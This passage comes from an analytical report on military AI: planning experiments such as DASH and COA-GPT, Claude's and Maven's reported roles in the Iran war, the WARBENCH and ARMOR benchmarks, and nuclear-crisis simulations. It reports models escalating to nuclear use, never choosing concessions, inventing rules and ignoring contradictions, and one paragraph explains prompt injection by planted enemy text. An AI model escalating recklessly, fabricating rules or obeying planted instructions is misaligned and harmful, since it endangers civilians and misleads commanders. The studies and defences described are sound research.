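The best-known experiment of this kind is COA-GPT, which Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory introduced in 2024. They had a language model write plans, let a person comment on them, and simulated them in a military version of the video game StarCraft II. They reported that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster than reinforcement-learning agents and kept closer to the commander's intentions. Language models have improved so much since then that the scores are mainly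 of historical interest. Bagci and colleagues' objection still applies, however, that systems like COA-GPT return a plan quickly but without a tested estimate of how likely it is to break a stated limit.

In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT to Fort Irwin in California for Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experiment. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a design in which leaders at several levels of command can direct the software by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory had found it hard to communicate intent to machines across a scattered team. Researchers can also swap components, including the AI, without rebuilding the rest. The aim is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The announcement, published five days before the exercise ended, is evidence that the Army takes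 the idea seriously, but not that the plans are good, because it gives no planning times, no measure of plan quality and no comparison with an unaided staff.

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, note that secrecy leaves few public evaluations of complete planning systems and makes their maturity hard to judge. Their South Korean proposal uses a language model to interpret the operational plan and wargaming models suited to each level of command to help develop courses of action. This division of labour seems sensible, because a language model can read an order that no optimiser could use, and a formula or simulator can then do the arithmetic, which a language model may get wrong.

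### DASH-1 and DASH-2

The most complete public figures on machine planning come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In each two-week event in Las Vegas, software teams build tools for air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each of the early experiments focused on one of those 13.

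In the Air Force's DASH-1 experiment in April 2025, a crew worked through one scenario in the usual way and then a similar one with AI tools. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's initial results. With the tools, the crew made decisions seven times faster, dealt with twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions, while the machines made about as many errors as people. The AI run came second, so practice may explain some of the gain, though probably not a sevenfold increase in speed.

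DASH-2, held in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. This is close to the radar-and-depot problem but has many more variables. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that when an order came in, the software produced a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. The options included Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers and cyber operations. Several battle managers found these options difficult because they knew mainly Air Force equipment. One said he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft for a surveillance task, when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger.

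Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the best-known figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The machines generated 10 courses of action in about 8 seconds, while the human staff generated 3 in about 16 minutes, a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster and that there were 30 times as many of them. The two accounts are inconsistent, since Claude's figures imply a factor of 120 in time and about three in the number of options. The officers may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task, but it is safe to say that the software took seconds to do work that took people minutes.

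The quality of the plans is harder to judge. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official account by Henley, puts the software's accuracy on a par with human performance. The general was more reserved, saying that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that a tool might, for example, propose a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, which is almost exactly the depot mistake. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the unit that hosts the experiments, attributed such mistakes to the Air Force not giving the software any weather variables in some runs. A person would have considered the weather without a reminder.

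Faults like this can be easy to fix once somebody finds them. Henley reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. But finding them takes expertise, because a plan with the wrong sensor for the weather looks reasonable.

The 8 seconds also exclude the time needed to check the plans. If an officer needs two minutes to check each of 10 plans, checking takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three plans unaided. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are not. Ranking the solutions helps because an officer can check only the top few, but if a cloud is missing from the data, the ranking cannot account for it and the affected options may stay near the top.

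### DASH-3

In September 2025, DASH-3 moved on to the next decision, turning a choice of weapon into a full course of action with routes, timing and supporting aircraft. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems that included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

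Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given the crews problems outside their normal training, which involved several services and had a one-hour limit. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also used approximations of the crews' usual networks and weapons data to keep the event unclassified.

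People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing material, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it, but the software did not. However, the company behind the 97 percent result had put all the data into a common format, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. In a real operation, somebody would have to do that work on data that change by the hour, and the times of 19 minutes and one minute do not include it. The simulation also still lacked weather, and organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually.

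Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the number of plans, the scores of the other tools or the rules for grading. A small sample alone would probably not explain the gap. If the crews had written only 25 plans, 12 of them viable, their true rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 69 percent, still far below 97 percent. The choice of problems matters more. DASH-3 is good evidence that well-prepared software can beat a stressed crew on unfamiliar problems, which do come up in war, but not that it would beat experienced planners on work they do every week. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

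Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps of battle management. If software handled all 13, got each one right 97 percent of the time with independent errors, and nobody corrected it, it would get all 13 right only 67 percent of the time. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that they were meant to plug into a larger system, not to replace planners.

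### Which kind of AI did DASH test?

The Air Force has kept the companies anonymous, and the published accounts do not describe how their tools work, so the 97 percent may not be a score for language models. Breaking Defense reported that the DASH-1 tools used AI agents, which often run on language models. In Henley's account of DASH-3, Ohlund says that his team saw no hallucinations but warns that they remain a risk with language models that lack training in military jargon, so some of the teams may have used language models. However, a conventional optimiser could easily produce 6,000 ranked answers in an hour.

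The results therefore cannot show whether language models plan well, or whether they plan better than an optimiser with the same data. The lack of hallucinations may mean that a language model worked accurately from a clean set of facts, or that the tool contained no language model. An army deciding whether to buy a system like COA-GPT can learn from DASH that preparing the data matters a great deal, but not which method to choose.

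### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force linked several AI tools together for the first time, in an experiment called MASH. Each simulation used three tools from different teams, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The first identified and categorised whatever had appeared, the second matched available weapons and other capabilities to it, and the third generated courses of action. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

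Linking tools saves the crew from retyping one tool's output into the next, but it also passes mistakes along. If the first tool labels a fuel truck as a missile launcher, the other two can work correctly and still produce a plan to destroy the truck. A crew that sees only the final plan is less likely to notice the error than one that approves each step.

Ohlund said that the analysis was continuing and that the early trends resembled those of previous rounds. The only figure is an estimate from one battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia, who said that a single tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. The team had also had a week of practice, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement.

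*DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) describes another DASH round, held in July 2026, in which teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and to generate courses of action quickly. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed while the crew was working. Earlier rounds mostly left out such changes, which may forbid a plan a few minutes after the software wrote it, even if it was valid at the time. Henley gives no speed or viability figures for the round. Ohlund wants future experiments to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The organisers will find it harder to agree on which plans are viable for those problems.

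## Language models as analysts' assistants

COA-GPT uses a language model to generate a whole plan. Most military uses are more modest. An analyst types a question in plain English and gets back an answer, a summary or a draft. In Maven Smart System, the language model is one of several components, and most of the facts in its answers come from other software. The reliability of those answers depends on what that software supplies and how closely the model sticks to it.

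### Retrieval, tools and agents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training fixes the numbers the model uses to compute those probabilities, so it has no information about this morning's drone reports or a classified manual that was not in its training data. Other software has to add such material to the prompt.

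Assistants usually answer questions about documents by retrieval. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe a retrieval system for Brazilian Air Force manuals that runs on a laptop with no internet connection. Software cuts the manuals into overlapping passages and converts each one into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the analyst's question in the same way and finds the 20 passages with the closest lists. A second, slower model compares each of these passages with the question in detail and keeps at most five. The language model then receives the question and those passages, with an instruction to rely on and cite them, and the analyst can open the cited page.

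A language model gets live data through a tool call. Developers give the model a list of functions, and instead of answering directly, it writes a structured request for one of them, such as "launchers, within 20 km of this point, last 24 hours". An ordinary program runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. Because the model has no direct access to the database, the program can refuse requests the user isn't permitted to make. An agent is a language model that makes several such calls, choosing each one based on the previous results. This lets it do longer jobs, but a wrong result early on can cause errors in every later step.

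According to CSIS, Maven's language models run through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects the system to models from outside companies. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions that use a language model without writing code.

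### One query through Maven

Palantir lists six basic functions for Maven: managing the battlespace, managing targets, planning and executing deliberate operations, computer-vision detections, foreign disclosure (deciding which intelligence allies may see) and generative AI. In 2024, the platform drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East.

Suppose an analyst asks, "Which vehicles near the coast road could be missile launchers, and which should we look at first?"

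| Step | Who or what does it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computer vision | Labels vehicles in satellite and drone images, and stores each detection with its time, place and confidence score |
| 2 | Language model | Turns the question into a database search and a document search |
| 3 | Database and retrieval software | Return 14 detections and three intelligence reports |
| 4 | Language model | Matches reports to detections and writes a ranked list, with a reason and a source for each entry |
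| 5 | Analyst | Opens the images, rejects wrong labels and nominates one vehicle |
| 6 | Recommendation algorithm | Ranks the available aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel |
| 7 | Language model | Drafts the strike request from the chosen records |
| 8 | Staff, lawyer and commander | Check the identification and the danger to civilians, and decide; a user then sends the order |

The example is made up, and some steps have better evidence than others. CSIS, drawing on public demonstrations, describes the detections, the ranking of aircraft and the order to strike. In March 2026 Palantir also showed agents answering plain-language questions about detections and recommending next steps. The ranked list in step 4 matches a use that a defence official described as possible. The draft in step 7 is an inference from a 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned features, in which an analyst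 asked an assistant for courses of action and then advanced the plan in the same window.

In this example the language model receives no images. If the detector has labelled a fuel truck as a launcher, the truck will appear on the list, perhaps with a convincing reason beside it. But if one of the three reports mentions fuel deliveries at that spot, the model could also expose the mistake, which the detector could not do because it has only the image.

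### Claude in the Iran war

Anthropic's Claude was the first leading commercial language model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and CSIS reports that it powered Maven's language features. Officials have confirmed on the record that US forces used it during the war in Iran, but not that it chose or ranked targets.

Several of these statements come from spring 2026, when the Pentagon was trying to drop Anthropic after a contract dispute. At a Senate hearing, Senator Mark Kelly quoted earlier testimony by the Pentagon's chief information officer that Claude's use in Iran operations was "active right now" (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon's Decision to Brand Anthropic a Risk*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month to begin moving off Anthropic's products (Bloomberg, *Pentagon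 Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described Claude's work as synthesising documents and improving logistics and supply chains (TechRepublic, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*).

Michael also told Kelly that Anthropic's terms of service, which still applied, prohibited battlefield management and targeting an adversary's military infrastructure, and that the department was avoiding those uses. He added that the department had blocked all updates to Claude, so the military was still using the version from early 2026.

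Press reports based mostly on anonymous sources describe a larger role. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal list of uses that includes "target identification". The Washington Post spoke to three people familiar with Maven, according to *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News International, 2026). According to an excerpt on the link blog skybrian-links, two of them said that during planning "Maven, powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Brennan Center says the Pentagon was reportedly also using AI to evaluate whether strikes were legal.

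The Post's sentence describes Maven and Claude together, so it does not establish what Claude did. Detectors and databases could have supplied the targets and coordinates while Claude summarised the reports about them, and that would fit Michael's account. If Claude produced the ranking, his account is hard to accept unless ranking does not count as targeting. Michael was also defending the decision to drop the company, which gave him a reason to stress how much the terms prohibited. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told The Jerusalem Post that Claude's role probably centred on open-source intelligence (publicly available material). Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear how, and how extensively, US forces used Maven and other AI tools in Iran.

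The clearest description of a chatbot ranking targets comes from an anonymous defence official interviewed by MIT Technology Review, in an article reposted by Infotechzy as *Defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting decisions* (2026). The official said staff might feed a list of possible targets into a generative AI system for classified settings and ask it which to strike first. People would then vet the answer. *AI in the Kill Chain*, Developments Today's summary of the same article, presents this possibility as something the military is already doing in Iran.

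A similar exaggeration followed a court filing in June. Stanley stated under oath that Project Maven was using Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and that Maven Smart System had enabled strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* credits Grok with a part in all of them, but the 2,000 figure describes the whole platform. Novara Media's *US Military Used Musk's Grok AI to Fire 2,000 Missiles at Iran* also notes that the statement gives no dates for Grok's use. If those were the first 96 hours of the war, Grok was probably not in Maven yet, because in mid-March Stanley still said a replacement for Claude was more than a month away.

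### What language models add

Before Project Maven, analysts often collected data from many separate systems, some of it as printouts. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, said that collecting the data took 97 percent of their time and left 3 percent for analysis. Most of the improvement since then comes from putting the data in one place, which does not require a language model. Adding a language model lets an officer search the data without knowing how the databases work or which one holds the answer.

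A language model can also combine written reports with detections. A detector might find tanker lorries at a depot on six of the past ten nights, while an intercepted message mentions a unit preparing to move. Neither fact means much on its own, and an analyst might not see both. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS takes the figure from Katrina Manson's book and cites no test to support it.

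Drafting is probably the most common use. *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), a paper by a US Air Force officer, lists uses for nearly every phase of joint planning, including extracting the essential tasks from a long order, building tables to compare courses of action, drafting annexes and writing situation reports. Much of this work needs no targeting data. The Pentagon runs a separate portal, GenAI.mil, which opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and later added Grok and ChatGPT (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Its version of Gemini is cleared for sensitive but unclassified information.

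Language models can translate a captured document in seconds, which lets a few linguists concentrate on the pages that matter. Names, slang and rarer languages still need a linguist's attention. Foreign disclosure is slow because staff have to check each product against rules about what a particular ally may see. Maven has a policy library that uses a language model to help with this. An error could give an ally something it should not have, so an officer still has to decide whether to release the product.

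### Coordinates, sums and confidence

A language model produces a coordinate token by token, like any other text, and a wrong digit can look as plausible as the right one. Swapping the last two digits of latitude 33.4512 gives 33.4521, which is about 100 metres further north and could move the target location from a missile launcher to a nearby farmhouse. A safer design has ordinary software copy the coordinates from the detection record into the strike request, so that the model writes only the prose around them.

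The largest current models rarely make mistakes in arithmetic such as fuel calculations, and they can pass the work to a calculator. Small models on an offline laptop are less dependable, and a staff officer cannot tell from the text whether the model calculated a figure or guessed it.

A model's stated confidence is harder to fix. A model can write that it is "90 percent confident", but it generates those words the same way as the rest of the answer. Like a detector's scores, the figure means little until testers have checked its calibration, and they need to check it again for each new model or kind of question.

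Answers can also change with the wording of the question. Software often picks tokens partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers, and a model may rank a list differently if the items arrive in another order. In the Brazilian study, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 5 of 10 questions right when it had to justify its answers and 7 of 10 when it gave only a letter. That difference is small, and the researchers had also reduced the randomness in the second run. A staff can do a similar check by shuffling a list of targets, asking for the ranking again and seeing whether the top five stay the same.

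### Hallucination and hidden instructions

Hallucinations in a command system take two main forms. The model may invent something, such as a radar site that appears in no report, or it may misstate a real source, for example by turning "possible launcher" into "launcher". An invented site usually has no source to cite, so an analyst who looks for one will notice. A misstatement comes with a genuine citation, so the analyst will find the error only by reading the cited report.

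Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent facts, but the search may return the wrong passage or miss the one report that contradicts the others. It also cannot detect that a document is out of date, so the model can quote and cite an old file accurately and still give a wrong answer. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that harm to civilians often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up such errors.

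An enemy can also plant instructions for the model in a document, and the model may follow them. This attack, known as prompt injection, works because the model receives the user's instructions and the text of retrieved documents as one stream of tokens and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. It matters more for intelligence staffs than for most offices, because much of what they read was written by the enemy or passed through enemy hands. The possible damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. A model that only summarises can produce a misleading summary, but an agent with permission to change records or send messages could do so on the enemy's instructions. The main defences are to give the model few permissions, to treat every outside document as untrusted and to have a person approve any action with consequences.

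### WARBENCH

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. Each model recommended a course of action. Military law experts wrote checklists, and three language models used them to grade the answers. Decision quality, scored from 0 to 1, covers the choice of targets, the allocation of forces, timing and the protection of one's own troops. Legal compliance is the share of legal constraints that the recommendations respected.

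| Model | Decision quality, open terrain | Decision quality, urban | Legal compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.71 | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.83 | 0.63 | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.59 | 75.6% | 5.1% |
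| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.39 | 0.16 | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The three lowest-ranked models are small enough to run on a laptop in the field, and they sometimes recommended strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects hospitals. Compressing these models to save memory made this worse. Llama 3.2 3B's compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent, and it still took 17 seconds per decision. Larger models mostly made subtler mistakes about proportionality. Reasoning in writing before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points among the five models that had such a mode.

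Conflicting information lowered scores more than missing information did. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84 with complete scenarios, 0.74 when the researchers deleted 40 percent of the sentences, and 0.52 when they deleted 60 percent. When they instead replaced 40 percent of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, it scored 0.48. Li and colleagues found that the models rarely became more cautious or asked for more information. They tended to follow one report and ignore the contradiction, or to fall back on comparing troop numbers.

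Part of that drop was unavoidable, because nobody can plan around a minefield if the sentence about it is missing. The study gives no scores for human officers under the same conditions. The behaviour is more informative than the score, since an officer given contradictory reports would be expected to point out the contradiction.

Another weakness is that the three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each helped to grade their own answers. On a sample of 27 scenarios, the judges agreed with human experts 85 to 93 percent of the time. Errors of that size could change the order of the top three models, but the gap between large and small models is far too wide for grading errors to explain.

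Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced the three models at the top of the table, and Microsoft had already replaced Phi-3 by the time of the tests. The newer models would probably score higher, but armed forces do not always use the newest ones. Because updates were blocked, the version of Claude that the US military used during the war could be no newer than early 2026, when Li and colleagues ran their tests.

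### ARMOR 2025 and the Brazilian study

Knowing a rule is easier than applying it, and Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, tested mainly the first. Their benchmark has 519 multiple-choice questions based on US documents about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o did best, with 95.4 percent, and Mistral 7B did worst, with 81.1 percent. No model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions. (The text mentions 21 models, but the results list 20.)

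One sample question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer restates the proportionality rule and adds that the unit must take feasible precautions. A model can get this right by recognising the rule, without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive in a particular case. Scores were lower on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Johns and colleagues also report that some models invented rules when asked to justify an action, though they do not say how often.

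Most of these models are old. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek R1 have successors, some of which appear in WARBENCH. Of the 20 listed models, 15 already scored above 90 percent, so a new one has little room to score higher, and a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model is ready for use.

Dantas and colleagues tested their offline system on ten multiple-choice questions about electromagnetic waves and antennas, the basics of a Brazilian manual for identifying electronic targets. Four air force image analysts took the same test and could consult the manual. Three got all ten right and the fourth got eight, and they took 26.5 minutes on average. The system, running the model Qwen2.5 14B, got eight right, the same as the lowest-scoring analyst, and took 7.1 minutes. Because the test had only ten questions, the system's true accuracy could be from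 about 44 to 97 percent.

The 7.1-minute result also comes from a mode in which the system answers with only a letter. When it had to justify each answer, which an analyst would need to check it, the test took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst's 15. The study's three models, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1, all have successors, and a better computer would shorten the times. A bigger limitation is that no analyst used the assistant in the study. The analysts rated the mental demand of writing a target report by hand at 6 out of 7, so help would be welcome, but no test has yet shown whether the system would reduce that load.

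### Can language models identify targets?

Many specialists would use language models for staff work but not for identifying targets. Perry comes close to this view, arguing that the models already speed up routine staff tasks but that analytical and operational roles require new standards of trust. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute goes further, saying the models are so inaccurate that selling their speed as a strategic advantage is "really a cover for indiscriminate targeting".

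The case for using language models in staff work depends on someone catching their mistakes before they do harm. That is reasonable for a supply annex, which a logistics officer will read and correct, but less so for a summary of 200 reports, because finding an omission means reading the reports. Ranking has the same problem, since analysts may never check a launcher that the model ranks 180th. Some staff work is already part of targeting. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that machines now do so much of the work of turning intelligence into targeting recommendations that a design flaw can easily have outsized effects.

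Many newer language models accept images, so the second premise, that they cannot see, is out of date. The Brazilian system, for instance, lets an analyst upload a reconnaissance photograph. Such a model might help where Maven's detectors failed, for example by describing a tank whose turret has been blown off. But WARBENCH, ARMOR 2025 and the Brazilian test all used text, so they provide no evidence on how well these models identify military equipment in images. Dantas and colleagues cite research on monitoring suspicious aircraft which found that image-reading models can make overconfident errors and draw conclusions that the picture does not support. Until somebody tests these models against Maven's detectors on the same imagery, the strongest objection to using them is that their error rate is unknown.

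Detectors are also faster and can scan every frame of many video feeds. Larger models are better suited to checking the few objects a detector has flagged. Such a check, like a human analyst's, adds less if it relies on the same blurred frame.

A language model's stated confidence is also unreliable, but so is a detector's. The Air Force program that was right 25 percent of the time reported 90 percent confidence. Developers can still measure a detector's errors on labelled images, and they could test a language model the same way if they fixed the question, the model version and the form of the answer. An analyst who types a new question each time is using the model in a way nobody has tested.

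It is also difficult to keep language models out of targeting by rule. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. In a system like Maven, users can also easily move from staff work into targeting by accident. An officer who asks for a summary of the reports on 14 vehicles is doing staff work, but if the officer then asks which of the 14 are launchers, the model is identifying targets, even if it has only text.

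A model can help with identification at less risk if staff use it to look for reasons not to strike. They could ask it for reports that a building has changed use, or for evidence that contradicts a vehicle's label. A false alarm would then take an analyst a few minutes to check, but a search that finds nothing would not prove that the target is lawful. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

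## Language models as strategic advisers

A military staff could ask a language model whether a navy should fire on a blockading ship, or how far to escalate if the enemy fires back. Such questions have no right answer to look up, whereas someone can usually find out whether a detector was right to label a vehicle as a launcher. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of US European Command feeding a model data on Russian troop movements and asking for ways to deter an attack. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use. But a model could influence the decision earlier, by shaping the assessments and options that reach a leader. To study this kind of judgement, researchers put models in simulated crises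 and record what they choose.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

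On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, described only in words: eight concessions or withdrawals, a return to the starting positions, 11 diplomatic, economic and conventional moves, and 10 nuclear ones. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made them one to three steps more escalatory. The opponent saw the result but not that it was an accident.

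Each model played 14 games against other models or itself. The table shows the share in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. The only exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Two of the options above that level are threats to attack cities, so the 95 percent figure may slightly overstate actual use. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

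Full nuclear war was much rarer. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it by accident in two games, after choosing a final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other. The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* focuses on the rule that causes such accidents.

King's College London's *Shall we play a game* found that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions or withdrawals. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence, but otherwise they "escalated or died trying", in the paper's words. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

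GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games without a deadline and games with one. It reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne warns that the deadline alone may not explain this, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one of them, the player was told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

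A strategic adviser also has to predict what the enemy will do, and the models did this fairly well except at decisive moments. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. It expected a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won.

### Eight models and 151 scenarios

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, published a benchmark that tests single decisions instead of whole games. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 on escalation and 25 each on arms control, on stopping another state's nuclear programme and on whether to acquire nuclear weapons. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts from these by putting different real states in the decision-maker's role and sometimes adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight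 models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order. There are no correct answers, so the scores measure how often a model chose each option.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, and nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, while Claude never did. But Gemini also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 percent of its answers.

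The models often gave different answers to the same escalation question:

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear and others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

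The rate at which the models chose a nuclear option also varied with the state they were advising, averaging 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised the option of a nuclear strike increased the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

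A model's tendency to escalate was a poor predictor of its other advice. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the seven other models. Every model advised against acquiring nuclear weapons in almost all of its answers.

Payne's 95 percent and the benchmark's 2 percent are closer than they look, because Payne's figure is a share of whole games rather than of individual answers. His games averaged about 31 decisions each. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of such games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably arises because each model in Payne's games faced an opponent who was also escalating, under rules that rewarded whoever escalated further.

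### The studies of 2024

Two earlier studies used models that are long out of date. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional nation for 14 turns, choosing from 27 possible actions. All five models tested escalated at first, even when the scenario began without a conflict, and some runs had sudden jumps in escalation that the researchers could not predict. Nuclear strikes were rare, making up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 percent of the time, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it."

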